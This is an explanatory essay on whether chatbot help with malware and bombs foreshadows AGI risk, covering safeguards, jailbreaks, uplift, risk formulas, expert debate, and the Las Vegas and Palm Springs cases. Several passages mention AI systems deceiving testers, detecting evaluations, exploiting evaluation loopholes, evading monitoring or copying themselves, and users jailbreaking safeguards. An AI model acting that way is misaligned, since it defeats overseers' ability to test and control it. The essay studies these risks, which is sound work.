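# Is AI help with malware and bomb-making today a warning of larger risks from AGI?

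## What counts as AI help with malware or a bomb, and how is it measured?

Malware is software written to damage or disrupt a computer system, or to get into it without permission. The general-purpose AI models behind chatbots can write parts of such software, and they can explain some of what a person would need to know to build a bomb. Their developers try to make them refuse but don't always succeed. Harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system is called misuse. Some people see this kind of misuse as an early form of the dangers they expect from artificial general intelligence, because they think it is a sign of larger attacks to come, draws on skills that an uncontrolled AI would need, or gives defenders practice. Others think the present harm is overstated and is weak evidence about what comes later.

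Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Worries about AGI include misuse on a larger scale and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

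Tests of what a chatbot refuses very often include requests for help with bombs and malware. Bengio and colleagues give four sample tricks for getting past a refusal, and three of them involve a request for bomb-making instructions. Their example of what a misuse detector looks for is a request to generate malware. Bomb-making is probably a popular test because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse to teach it to a stranger, and it is easy to see whether the model refused. Malware is harder to test because a security engineer probing her own company's network may ask for much the same code as a thief, so a model that refuses both is turning away a legitimate user.

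A refusal test records only whether the model answered. The answer may be wrong, it may also be available through a search engine, or the person asking may be unable to act on it.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and open-weight models

Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop misuse. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the answers they rate well. They can also add filters, which are separate programs that check what the user types and what the model writes, and block whatever looks dangerous. They can monitor accounts for signs of misuse and ban the users responsible. Developers combine these safeguards because each one fails some of the time.

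A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards should block. Developers collect successful jailbreaks and train the next version of the model to resist them, and attackers then find new ones. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They add that many current models resist most older jailbreaks.

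Filters and bans depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer, and run it on their own computer. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that such a release gives more people access and lets them modify the model, while the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. A user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If so, a closed model's safeguards delay access to a given ability by less than a year, after which a determined user can remove the refusals from a comparable open-weight model.

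### The steps from intent to harm

To carry out an attack, a person needs a motive, knowledge and materials, and must build the weapon, avoid detection and use it. AI help matters when it gets someone past a step where they would otherwise have been stuck. Which steps it can help with depends on the kind of system. A text-only model reads and writes text, including computer code. An agent can also use tools to run programs, open web pages and create files, and it can work through a long task with little supervision.

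| Step | Bomb | Malware | Within reach of a text-only model | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Grievance, ideology | Often money, sometimes espionage or sabotage | Conversation that feeds a grievance or cools it | Little |
| Knowledge | How a device works, and why it fails | How the target's software works, and where it is weak | Explanation and troubleshooting | Searches, and for malware tests of what it finds |
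| Materials | Physical goods, some under legal control | A computer, a connection, sometimes stolen passwords | Advice | At most an online order for a bomb; much of what malware needs |
| Construction | Work by hand | Writing and testing code | Advice for a bomb; the code itself for malware | Nothing for a bomb; for malware, running the code and fixing its errors |
| Avoiding detection | Sellers, neighbours, police | Antivirus programs, network monitoring, investigators | Advice; changes to code | For malware, repeated trial and correction |
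| Use | Someone must deliver the device | A connection to the target | Planning | For malware, the attack itself |

The move from text to agents changes nearly every row for malware, since the whole attack can happen on computers, but it changes very little for a bomb, since a chatbot can't do the physical work. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons still face serious barriers in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. A bomb-maker faces broadly similar obstacles.

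The knowledge step has two parts: getting instructions and working out what went wrong when they fail. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that would-be mass attackers have historically lacked ability more than motive. Yet bomb manuals have always circulated, and by his account nearly half of lone attackers already consult them. A capable model may be able to tell attackers what went wrong, which a manual cannot do. Many of these people have nobody else to ask, and he cites a study of lone actors in plots between 1990 and 2012 that classed 52.9% of them as socially isolated. Klempner works for Alice, an AI safety company, so he has a commercial interest in the problem being serious, but the distinction still seems right. If troubleshooting help is harder to find than instructions, then testing whether a model will recite instructions measures the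 less important part.

### Uplift, and the baseline behind it

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with the best help otherwise available, such as a web search. When a chatbot repeats a page that any search would find, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework around this comparison. It assesses marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing technology or some other reference point. They wrote it for open-weight models, but the steps suit any model. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to assess the risk that already exists without the model and the defences that already exist against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds, judges how easily defenders could adapt,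 and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete, meaning that the studies, taken alone, did not show an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. They also applied the framework themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. They said that malware needed a separate analysis, and complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. The low rating dates from early 2024 and concerns much weaker models than today's, so it has held up less well than the framework.

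A claim that a model "adds little risk" is hard to interpret unless it states what the model was compared with. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of weapons and cyber risk typically compare a model's output with what an internet search turns up. A developer could instead compare a new model with those already on the market, but the same paper calls this a slippery slope when it becomes the test for release. If, hypothetically, each new model added 5% to the risk left by the previous one, each increase would look small, but the risk would be 63% higher after ten releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that baselines differ between developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open-weight models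 still make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

### A formula for expected harm

Simple multiplication shows where AI help would enter:

**expected yearly harm = would-be attackers × share who try × share not caught × chance the attack works × harm per attack**

Each share is out of the people who completed the previous step. "Share not caught" is the share left after interdiction, which is when police or intelligence services discover and stop a plot before the attack. "Harm per attack" means harm per successful attack. Every number in the table below is invented.

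| Case | Would-be attackers | Share who try | Share not caught | Chance it works | Casualties per attack | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 5 | 30 |
| AI makes attacks work more often | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| AI helps attackers stay hidden | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 5 | 45 |
| AI improves attacks but leaves a trail | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

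In the first row, 50 people try, 15 of them escape the police, 6 attacks work, and 30 people are hurt or killed. Raising the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5 increases harm by a quarter, and raising the share not caught from 0.30 to 0.45 increases it by half. As the last row shows, AI can make each attack more competent and still lower total harm if attackers type their plans into a company's chatbot and the company or the police notice. The model's technical skill alone is therefore not enough to work out its effect on harm.

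The share who try may be the most sensitive term. Klempner's rule is that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort a plot requires doubles. By the same rule, AI that halved the effort would double the share who try, from 0.05 to 0.10, and raise the invented total from 30 to 60. That increase is larger than any in the table, but it depends on a rule that is suspiciously simple. Klempner also concludes from the rule that safeguards on closed models remain useful even though open-weight models exist, because switching to an open model and removing its refusals takes effort, which makes some people quit.

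The average also doesn't show how much of the expected harm comes from rare disasters. If one successful attack in a thousand killed 10,000 people instead of 5, expected yearly harm would roughly triple, to about 90 deaths, but nearly every year would look the same as before. Malware mostly causes financial loss and disruption, and one person can use it to attack many targets, so the formula needs an added term for attempts per attacker.

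Researchers have begun to do this with real estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first use historical rates, incident reports and expert review to estimate every term for a world in which attackers don't use language models, and then estimate how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same approach to scenarios ranging from simple phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) to state espionage. It uses a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of one event can depend on the outcome of others. This deals with the main weakness of the table above, in which one number changes while the others stay fixed.

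### Plausible, workable, observed

In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Goldstein and Sastry sort the evidence on misuse into three kinds: plausibility, performance and observed use. Goldstein was at Georgetown University and Sastry at OpenAI.

Plausibility means that the system can do the harmful thing at all, even once. The usual test is red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and try to get a dangerous answer. They can do it fairly quickly and before the model is released to the public. But a success does not show whether the answer is more useful than what a search engine would find. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens. The result spread widely among policymakers and journalists, although nobody had checked whether Google would have done as well, and later studies that made the comparison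 had less clear results. A failure shows even less. It usually means only that the testers could not get the model to do something, and a better prompt, extra software tools or further training might bring out the ability they missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the job. Researchers use fixed sets of test questions, cost estimates and controlled trials, which measure uplift by comparing people who have the AI with people who have only the web. For hacking, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing the AI with existing specialist software, with one person using that software, or with a large team using it. An expensive, unreliable system whose malware is no better than what criminals already have poses little extra threat. Performance tests can also be unrealistic, partly because the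 volunteers are not terrorists. No ethics board will let researchers test whether volunteers can build a working weapon, so researchers often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, as Bengio and colleagues note. The test may also use a model with its safeguards on when the attacker would have a copy without them.

Observed use is evidence that people have actually used AI to help with malware or bombs. It comes from companies' monitoring of their own users, from journalists and other outside investigators, and from databases of incidents. Goldstein and Sastry want to know exactly what people used the system for, who they were, and how often it happened. Predictions of misuse can be badly wrong. They give the example of US government analysts in the 1980s, who feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals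 using encryption to hide.

Attackers try to stay hidden, however, so the known cases are an incomplete sample, and perhaps a skewed one if careless people get caught more often. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with the developer. Even a complete chat log shows only that an attacker consulted a model, and he might have built the same device from a manual. Even if few known attacks have involved AI so far, that is weak evidence about the next, more capable model.

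Performance tests mainly help estimate the chance, in the formula, that an attack works. Observed use is a better guide to how many people try and how many get caught. Neither directly measures the harm from a kind of attack that has never happened.

Goldstein and Sastry say that their framework mainly covers people using AI, not agents acting on their own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out a similar limit for baselines. Loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense, because without the AI there is no attacker whose success could be measured.

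## Why do some see an early form of AGI risk, and others an overstated harm?

Sceptics and worried observers often accept the same facts. Suppose a chatbot explains part of an attack to someone who could have found most of it online. Both can agree that the answer added little and still disagree about whether the exchange matters, because the worried observers are thinking about what a much better model would do with the same request.

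The disagreement resembles an older division among researchers who study AI's effects on society, between those who work on "near-term" problems and those who work on "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that these labels combine several distinctions. "Near-term" can describe the capabilities of existing systems or the effects society already feels, yet an existing system can have effects decades from now. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, a digest from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four dimensions for comparing such problems: capabilities, impact, certainty and extremity. AI-written malware needs only existing capabilities, does its damage soon, certainly happens and is seldom catastrophic, whereas a disaster caused by AGI would need more advanced capabilities, may never happen and would be extreme. People who call the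 malware an early form of the disaster therefore need to show why the harm would become more extreme as capabilities advance.

### The argument from continuity

1. General skill drives both small and large misuse. Developers don't add malware-writing to a model as a separate feature. As Bengio and colleagues point out, systems that write working code also help create malware, and systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Improvements meant for paying customers therefore also improve the help on offer to attackers, whatever the size of the attack they have in mind.
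2. Potential harm grows with skill. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the historical case: technology has let a single person do more and more harm over time, and the danger rises as more people get hold of it. If a tool could cause a catastrophe and nearly everyone had it, one malicious person would be enough.
3. Defences take time to build. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that societies usually adapt to the risks of new technology, as Britain did with pedestrian collisions and smoking, but that adaptation usually benefits from deliberate planning and effort. People who wait for a large attack before they start will probably finish too late.

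Present misuse therefore deserves attention even where the harm is small, because it gives an early warning of what more skilled models will help people do.

Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, measured by how long a human programmer would need. If that threefold yearly growth continued while engineers spent three years building a defence, agents would by then handle tasks 27 times as long, or about 13.5 hours. A defence designed around the first year's attacks would be badly out of date.

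Task length measures skill, however, and the step from skill to harm is the weakest part of the argument. In the formula for expected harm, better advice mainly raises the chance that an attack works, which can't go above 1. With the invented figures used earlier, raising that chance from 0.4 to 1 would increase yearly casualties from 30 to 75. That would be a serious increase, but the attacks would still be small. Misuse would become catastrophic only if AI greatly increased the number of attacks or the harm per attack, for example by bringing a much deadlier weapon within an amateur's reach. To argue that misuse could become catastrophic, CeSIA assumes that transformative AI will be more powerful than every earlier tool, which is more or less what the sceptics dispute.

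Malware fits the continuity argument better than bombs do, because one person can attack many targets and software can do the repetitive work. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini expects models to enable phishing and other cyberattacks on a large scale because they cost so much less than human attackers. He considers this slightly more speculative than the harms AI already causes, but more likely than what he calls "Doom". In his view, the damage could become very bad without AGI or any new kind of attack.

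### Three meanings of "precursor"

People who call today's misuse a precursor of AGI risk may be making any of three claims, and one can be true while the others are false.

The predictive reading is that small misuse today forecasts catastrophic misuse later. It would be false if the models that help most with small attacks were not the ones that help most with large attacks. It would also be false if models kept getting better at helping with both, but some obstacle other than knowledge continued to prevent large attacks. Researchers can test for the first possibility, but they would have to wait to see whether the second is true.

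On the shared-capability reading, the skills people misuse today are the ones an AI would need to act against its developers' wishes. This would be false if loss of control depended mainly on other skills, or if AI systems, however skilled, had no tendency to act that way. Malware again fits better than bombs, because an AI that copied itself onto other computers or evaded its monitoring would be using many of a malware author's skills, while knowing how a bomb works is of little use to software that can't physically build one.

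The preparation reading is that work on misuse now builds tools and institutions that people will need later. It would be wrong if the tools did not work against later risks. For example, a filter that checks users' messages for bomb questions does nothing about an agent that misbehaves without being asked. The reading would also fail if misuse work took money and staff away from more useful preparation.

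The developers' own safety frameworks come closest to combining the predictive and preparation readings. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add protections. A threshold makes sense only if a developer can measure growing ability and act before the harm occurs. Similarly, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Caution about lawsuits or bad publicity could also explain this behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the companies believe a forecast of catastrophe.

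Bengio and colleagues are more careful than either camp. They accept that useful skills are also dangerous ones, and they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. But they make no policy recommendations, and they classify loss of control as a malfunction, like unreliable answers, rather than as malicious use. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Their evidence ends before December 2025, so this judgement doesn't cover models released since. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Those skills could matter a great deal for loss of control, but testing whether a model will write malware doesn't measure them.

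People who disagree about which reading is right can still support the same work. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected policy projects through what legal scholars call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For instance, someone worried about ransomware and someone worried about rogue AI could both want hospitals to have better computer security. Their agreement would leave open whether ransomware is evidence about the risk of rogue AI.

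### The argument that the harm is overstated

1. The information is already public. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point about biological weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as most people do. But information about such weapons is widely available online, so they see bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk.
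2. Materials, practical skill and motive are the limits. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, note that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics. AI can't remove these problems. Most people with access to dangerous information also have no wish to use it.
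3. Developers gain from alarming claims. A company that warns that its model might help someone build a weapon is also advertising how capable the model is. If the warning leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, it keeps out smaller rivals as well. The public should therefore discount what developers say about the danger of their own products.

AI therefore adds little to the attacks people carry out today, and such a small addition is poor evidence about AGI. Governments would do better to strengthen defences that work whatever tool an attacker uses.

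Narayanan and Kapoor, who make these arguments, still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Kapoor was also in the writing group for the report by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

### Where to stop an attacker

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI, but they doubt that developers can prevent it by training models to refuse. Whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. In their example, an attacker gathers personal details about a company's employees from social media, picks out those who have posted a lot about themselves, writes them persuasive phishing emails and uses the passwords they send back. None of these tasks has to look malicious on its own. A model that writes only the email doesn't have the information to distinguish phishing from marketing, because the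 plan that connects the steps is in the attacker's own software.

More information about the user could help a model distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that giving a model wide access to private data breaks the basic security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. It also creates a new way for the data to leak. They conclude that safeguards inside the model will either block legitimate users or fail against determined attackers, and that this is unlikely ever to change.

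Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the points an attack must pass through or reach. For phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they are checks on people who try to buy the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use for refusal training because it puts off casual attackers. They also want defenders to have capable models, since a model that refuses to look for software flaws can't help the people who need to fix them.

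This argument is convincing for phishing and for much malware. It is less convincing for bombs, because a request for working instructions itself supplies much of the missing context. The phishing example also depends on what a model can infer from one task, while a developer that monitors an account can see a series of tasks. An attacker can evade this monitoring by splitting the work between accounts or companies, or by running an open-weight model at home.

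Kapoor and Narayanan explained the argument further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a response to the writer Derek Thompson. They forecast slow economic change because adoption is slow, as companies have to reorganise before they get much out of a new technology. Criminals don't have to reorganise, so the argument about misuse relies instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Automated tools for finding software flaws have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders came out ahead because they had better access to their own systems.

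That same history includes the internet's early years, when worms (malware that spreads by itself) caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They also think governments have done too little about this risk. Narayanan sounded more confident in earlier lecture slides on the same thesis, where he answered the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". Given the essay's concessions, the sceptical case on malware depends on defenders doing work that many of them have so far put off.

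The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within about two to ten years and then to become far more capable than people. Its members accept that monitoring and similar controls are useful in the early stages and might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited, but they don't expect it to stay limited. They argue that ordinary security relies on defenders knowing which systems are on their side, most attackers having fewer resources than a state, and no hacker being able to overthrow the legal order that protects the victim. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password is enough against ordinary criminals and nothing is enough against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In their view, a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable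 than any person, would be at least as capable an attacker as Mossad.

If that is right, it also weakens the preparation reading. Practice against phishing gangs and lone bombers would buy time early on but teach people little about an opponent of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the worry about AGI is misplaced, are more confident than the group most worried about it that today's defences will carry over. They write that the defences needed against misuse will also protect against AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

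### When a risk is speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against the intent of its developer or user, as a speculative risk. They don't apply the term to misuse. A risk is speculative in their sense if nobody knows whether it is really zero, and further observation or research could answer the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war different because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

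Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of misalignment might be zero. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give such a system that power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would stop using it long before anyone let it run a factory. A more sophisticated worry is that an AI might behave well in tests and badly once it had power. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers already test for, and one that advances in AI will help them detect.

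A simple product makes it easier to see what is at stake:

**chance of catastrophe = chance the assumptions hold × chance of catastrophe if they hold**

Suppose, for illustration, that the assumptions behind a speculative risk have a 0.1 chance of being true, and that the chance of catastrophe if they are true is 0.2. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.02, or 2%. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection has no obvious reason to treat this risk differently from a well-understood hazard with the same 2% chance. But research on the speculative risk could be very valuable, because a study that settled whether the assumptions hold would cut the risk to zero or raise it to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the research and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal. They reject multiplying the two numbers, however, because there is no set of similar past events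 or precise model from which to get either one, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction is incoherent and would be a bad guide even if it were coherent. Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project's other example is Covid-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions and treated their uncertainty as a reason to carry on as if nothing would happen.

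The nuclear comparison doesn't fully refute the distinction. Nuclear weapons exist and governments have used them, so nobody thinks the risk of nuclear war is zero, but some informed people do think the risk of a paperclip catastrophe is zero. Still, the comparison shows that disagreement among forecasters can't be the reason for setting a risk aside. The Covid example is weaker because the AI Futures Project picked it knowing how it turned out. Its members mention the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a warning that proved false, and neither side has counted how often such warnings come true.

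They disagree about timing as well. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work, takes Narayanan and Kapoor to be saying that laws against AGI's catastrophic harms would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan and Kapoor do compare planning too far ahead to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project answers that people often regret starting late even on slow problems, such as antibiotic resistance, climate change, government debt and housing prices. The two groups agree on many policies, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". Their main remaining policy disagreement is over whether to make society more resilient or restrict who can have powerful models.

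Evidence about malware is still relevant to misalignment, but only in a limited way. A model that writes better malware has more of the skills that an uncontrolled AI might use. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the assumption that an AI would act against its developers, and the malware a model writes is no evidence either way.

### How terrorists take up new technology

Terrorism researchers have their own reasons for expecting modest change. Byman and Subrahmanian describe most terrorist groups as technologically conservative. Groups prefer methods that already work because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose them to the police. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to bring "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", with larger effects on propaganda, recruitment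 and fraud. They also expect it to help police and intelligence services search messages, travel records and financial data.

*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), Broekaert and Clarke's Hudson Institute study of the Islamic State, criticises the assumption that terrorists master every new technology quickly while governments always lag behind. Broekaert and Clarke distinguish explicit knowledge, which a manual can convey, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs became deadlier through years of trial and error. Their quality fell towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. If written instructions had been enough, losing the engineers would have mattered much less. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst possible attacks worse but only moderately worsens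 the more likely ones.

Those who see an early form of AGI risk don't find the small effect so far reassuring. Terrorists typically take up a technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, improvement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the security services. Low harm is expected in the experimental phase, whether or not a breakthrough is coming. Experts have misjudged such threats in both directions. Earlier assessments overstated the threat from virtual reality, while many analysts dismissed early warnings about drones because they imagined terrorists copying large military aircraft. The Islamic State adapted small drones instead.

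Broekaert and Clarke's evidence is also limited, because they read the open channels of the Islamic State's main chat server, in five languages, but not private chats. They found that supporters discussed using AI for explosives and cyberattacks more often than they showed results. They consider it almost certain that more would-be attackers will ask chatbots for personal advice. They class an AI-assisted attack with chemical or biological weapons as a "Gray Swan", an event that analysts can foresee but consider unlikely.

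Both studies are good evidence against the idea that better AI automatically means much worse terrorism. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because they are based on how human groups with limited expertise have used consumer technology. If a future system could supply the missing expertise, the historical pattern might not hold. Motive is also a less reliable limit than it seems. Most groups avoid indiscriminate mass killing because it would alienate their supporters, but Byman and Subrahmanian warn about cults and nihilistic individuals who have no such supporters.

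### Scattered documents and assembled advice

The claim that the information is already public is an old one. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their 2026 essay that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Sceptics can fairly say that the internet caused similar alarm when it was new.

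Unlike a web page, however, a chatbot can answer questions. In one conversation, it can help someone find scattered information, decide which sources to trust and fill the gaps. Byman and Subrahmanian, who are sceptics on the whole, accept that although much of the information is already online, AI can organise and personalise it and suggest ways past problems, which they see as the main change. Klempner draws the same distinction between a manual and a model that can troubleshoot. So even if every fact in a chatbot's answer is public, the conversation may have helped more than that suggests.

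The sceptics can answer that reading even an excellent explanation doesn't give a beginner a manual skill, and that a confident but wrong answer may set them back. A chatbot may also be unable to tell what went wrong if the user describes the problem badly. Experiments can measure how far interactive advice can replace practice, and uplift trials try to do so.

A chatbot can also replace a human adviser. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's argument that terrorists have to communicate to plan well, but each communication gives the police something to find. The Islamic State has used "virtual planners", operatives who coach attackers online, and every exchange with one carries that risk. An attacker who consults a model on his own computer can get some of that coaching without contacting anyone.

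### Who gains from the alarm

Developers have a motive to exaggerate the dangers, and so do companies that sell protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can build powerful models would reduce competition, which would benefit the leading companies. But companies that sell access to a model also have an obvious reason to play down its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor report that some of the opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies.

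A developer's motive can be a reason to check its claim closely, but it can't show that the claim is false. The sensible response to a developer's warning, or to its assurance that its model is safe, is to look for evidence from people who don't profit from it. The argument about motives also does little to weaken the continuity argument, because none of the continuity premises depends on a developer's word.

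### Which premises evidence can settle

The table sorts the main premises by what could show them to be wrong.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General skill drives both small and large misuse | Empirical | Models that get better at code and science but no better at harmful tasks |
| Potential harm grows with skill | Empirical for small attacks, a forecast for catastrophic ones | Much more skilled models and no rise in harm per attack |
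| Defences take time to build | Empirical | Cases where defenders caught up within months |
| The information is already public | Empirical, but incomplete without a comparison | People with AI doing clearly better than people with a search engine |
| Materials, practical skill and motive are the limits | Empirical | Attackers with AI getting past steps that used to stop people like them |
| Developers gain from alarming claims | Empirical, but about motives | Warnings that cost developers more than they bring in |
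| AI will far surpass people within about ten years | A forecast | Ten years without it |
| Speculative risks deserve less weight | A rule for making decisions | Only a better argument |

The claim that harm grows with skill is hardest to test for catastrophic attacks, because years without one are only weak evidence against the risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI adds no risk of a catastrophic attack and that it adds a 1% risk each year. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years passing without such an attack is about 90%. After ten such years, that person should still put the chance that the risk is real at about 47%, down from 50%.

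## Have chatbots helped people make bombs?

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just after its driver, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself. Livelsberger was a decorated Green Beret (a US Army special forces soldier) who had deployed to Afghanistan twice. He left notes describing the explosion as a stunt to wake the country up to its troubles. Seven people suffered minor injuries, according to *Suspect used ChatGPT in Cybertruck blast in Las Vegas*, in The News International.

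Within a week, the police announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Fortune (2025) reported that he had looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, describes police slides showing more of his questions, which he had typed several days before the explosion. He asked about explosives and about where he could legally buy guns, fireworks and explosive material along his route.

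OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but many of his questions support the claim, since anyone can look up Arizona's fireworks law or find a gun shop with a search engine. ChatGPT may still have saved him time or put scattered facts in a useful order. But a special forces soldier needed less help than almost anyone, and without ChatGPT he would very likely have driven the same truck to the same hotel after more searching. The case is good evidence that attackers use chatbots, but not that chatbots make them more dangerous. We can't conclude much from the low number of injuries either, since he wanted a spectacle and may not have been trying to kill a crowd.

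The bombing in Palm Springs, California, did far more damage. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died in an explosion that gutted a fertility clinic and shattered the windows of nearby buildings. Officials called it terrorism and said it was possibly the largest bomb scene in Southern California's history. The following month, federal agents arrested Daniel Park of Washington state. The US Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* alleges that he shipped and paid for large amounts of a chemical used in explosives.

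The complaint against Park also says that Bartkus asked an AI chat application about explosives, mainly about making a powerful one, three days before Park came to stay with him in January (*Man charged over US fertility clinic bombing*, Kyabram Free Press). Park stayed for two weeks (Los Angeles Times, 2025). *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) adds that the two men met in fringe online forums, shared a belief that people should stop having children, and experimented together in Bartkus's garage. Investigators who searched Park's home found more chemicals and handwritten notes on explosives. These are allegations in a criminal complaint, not findings by a court.

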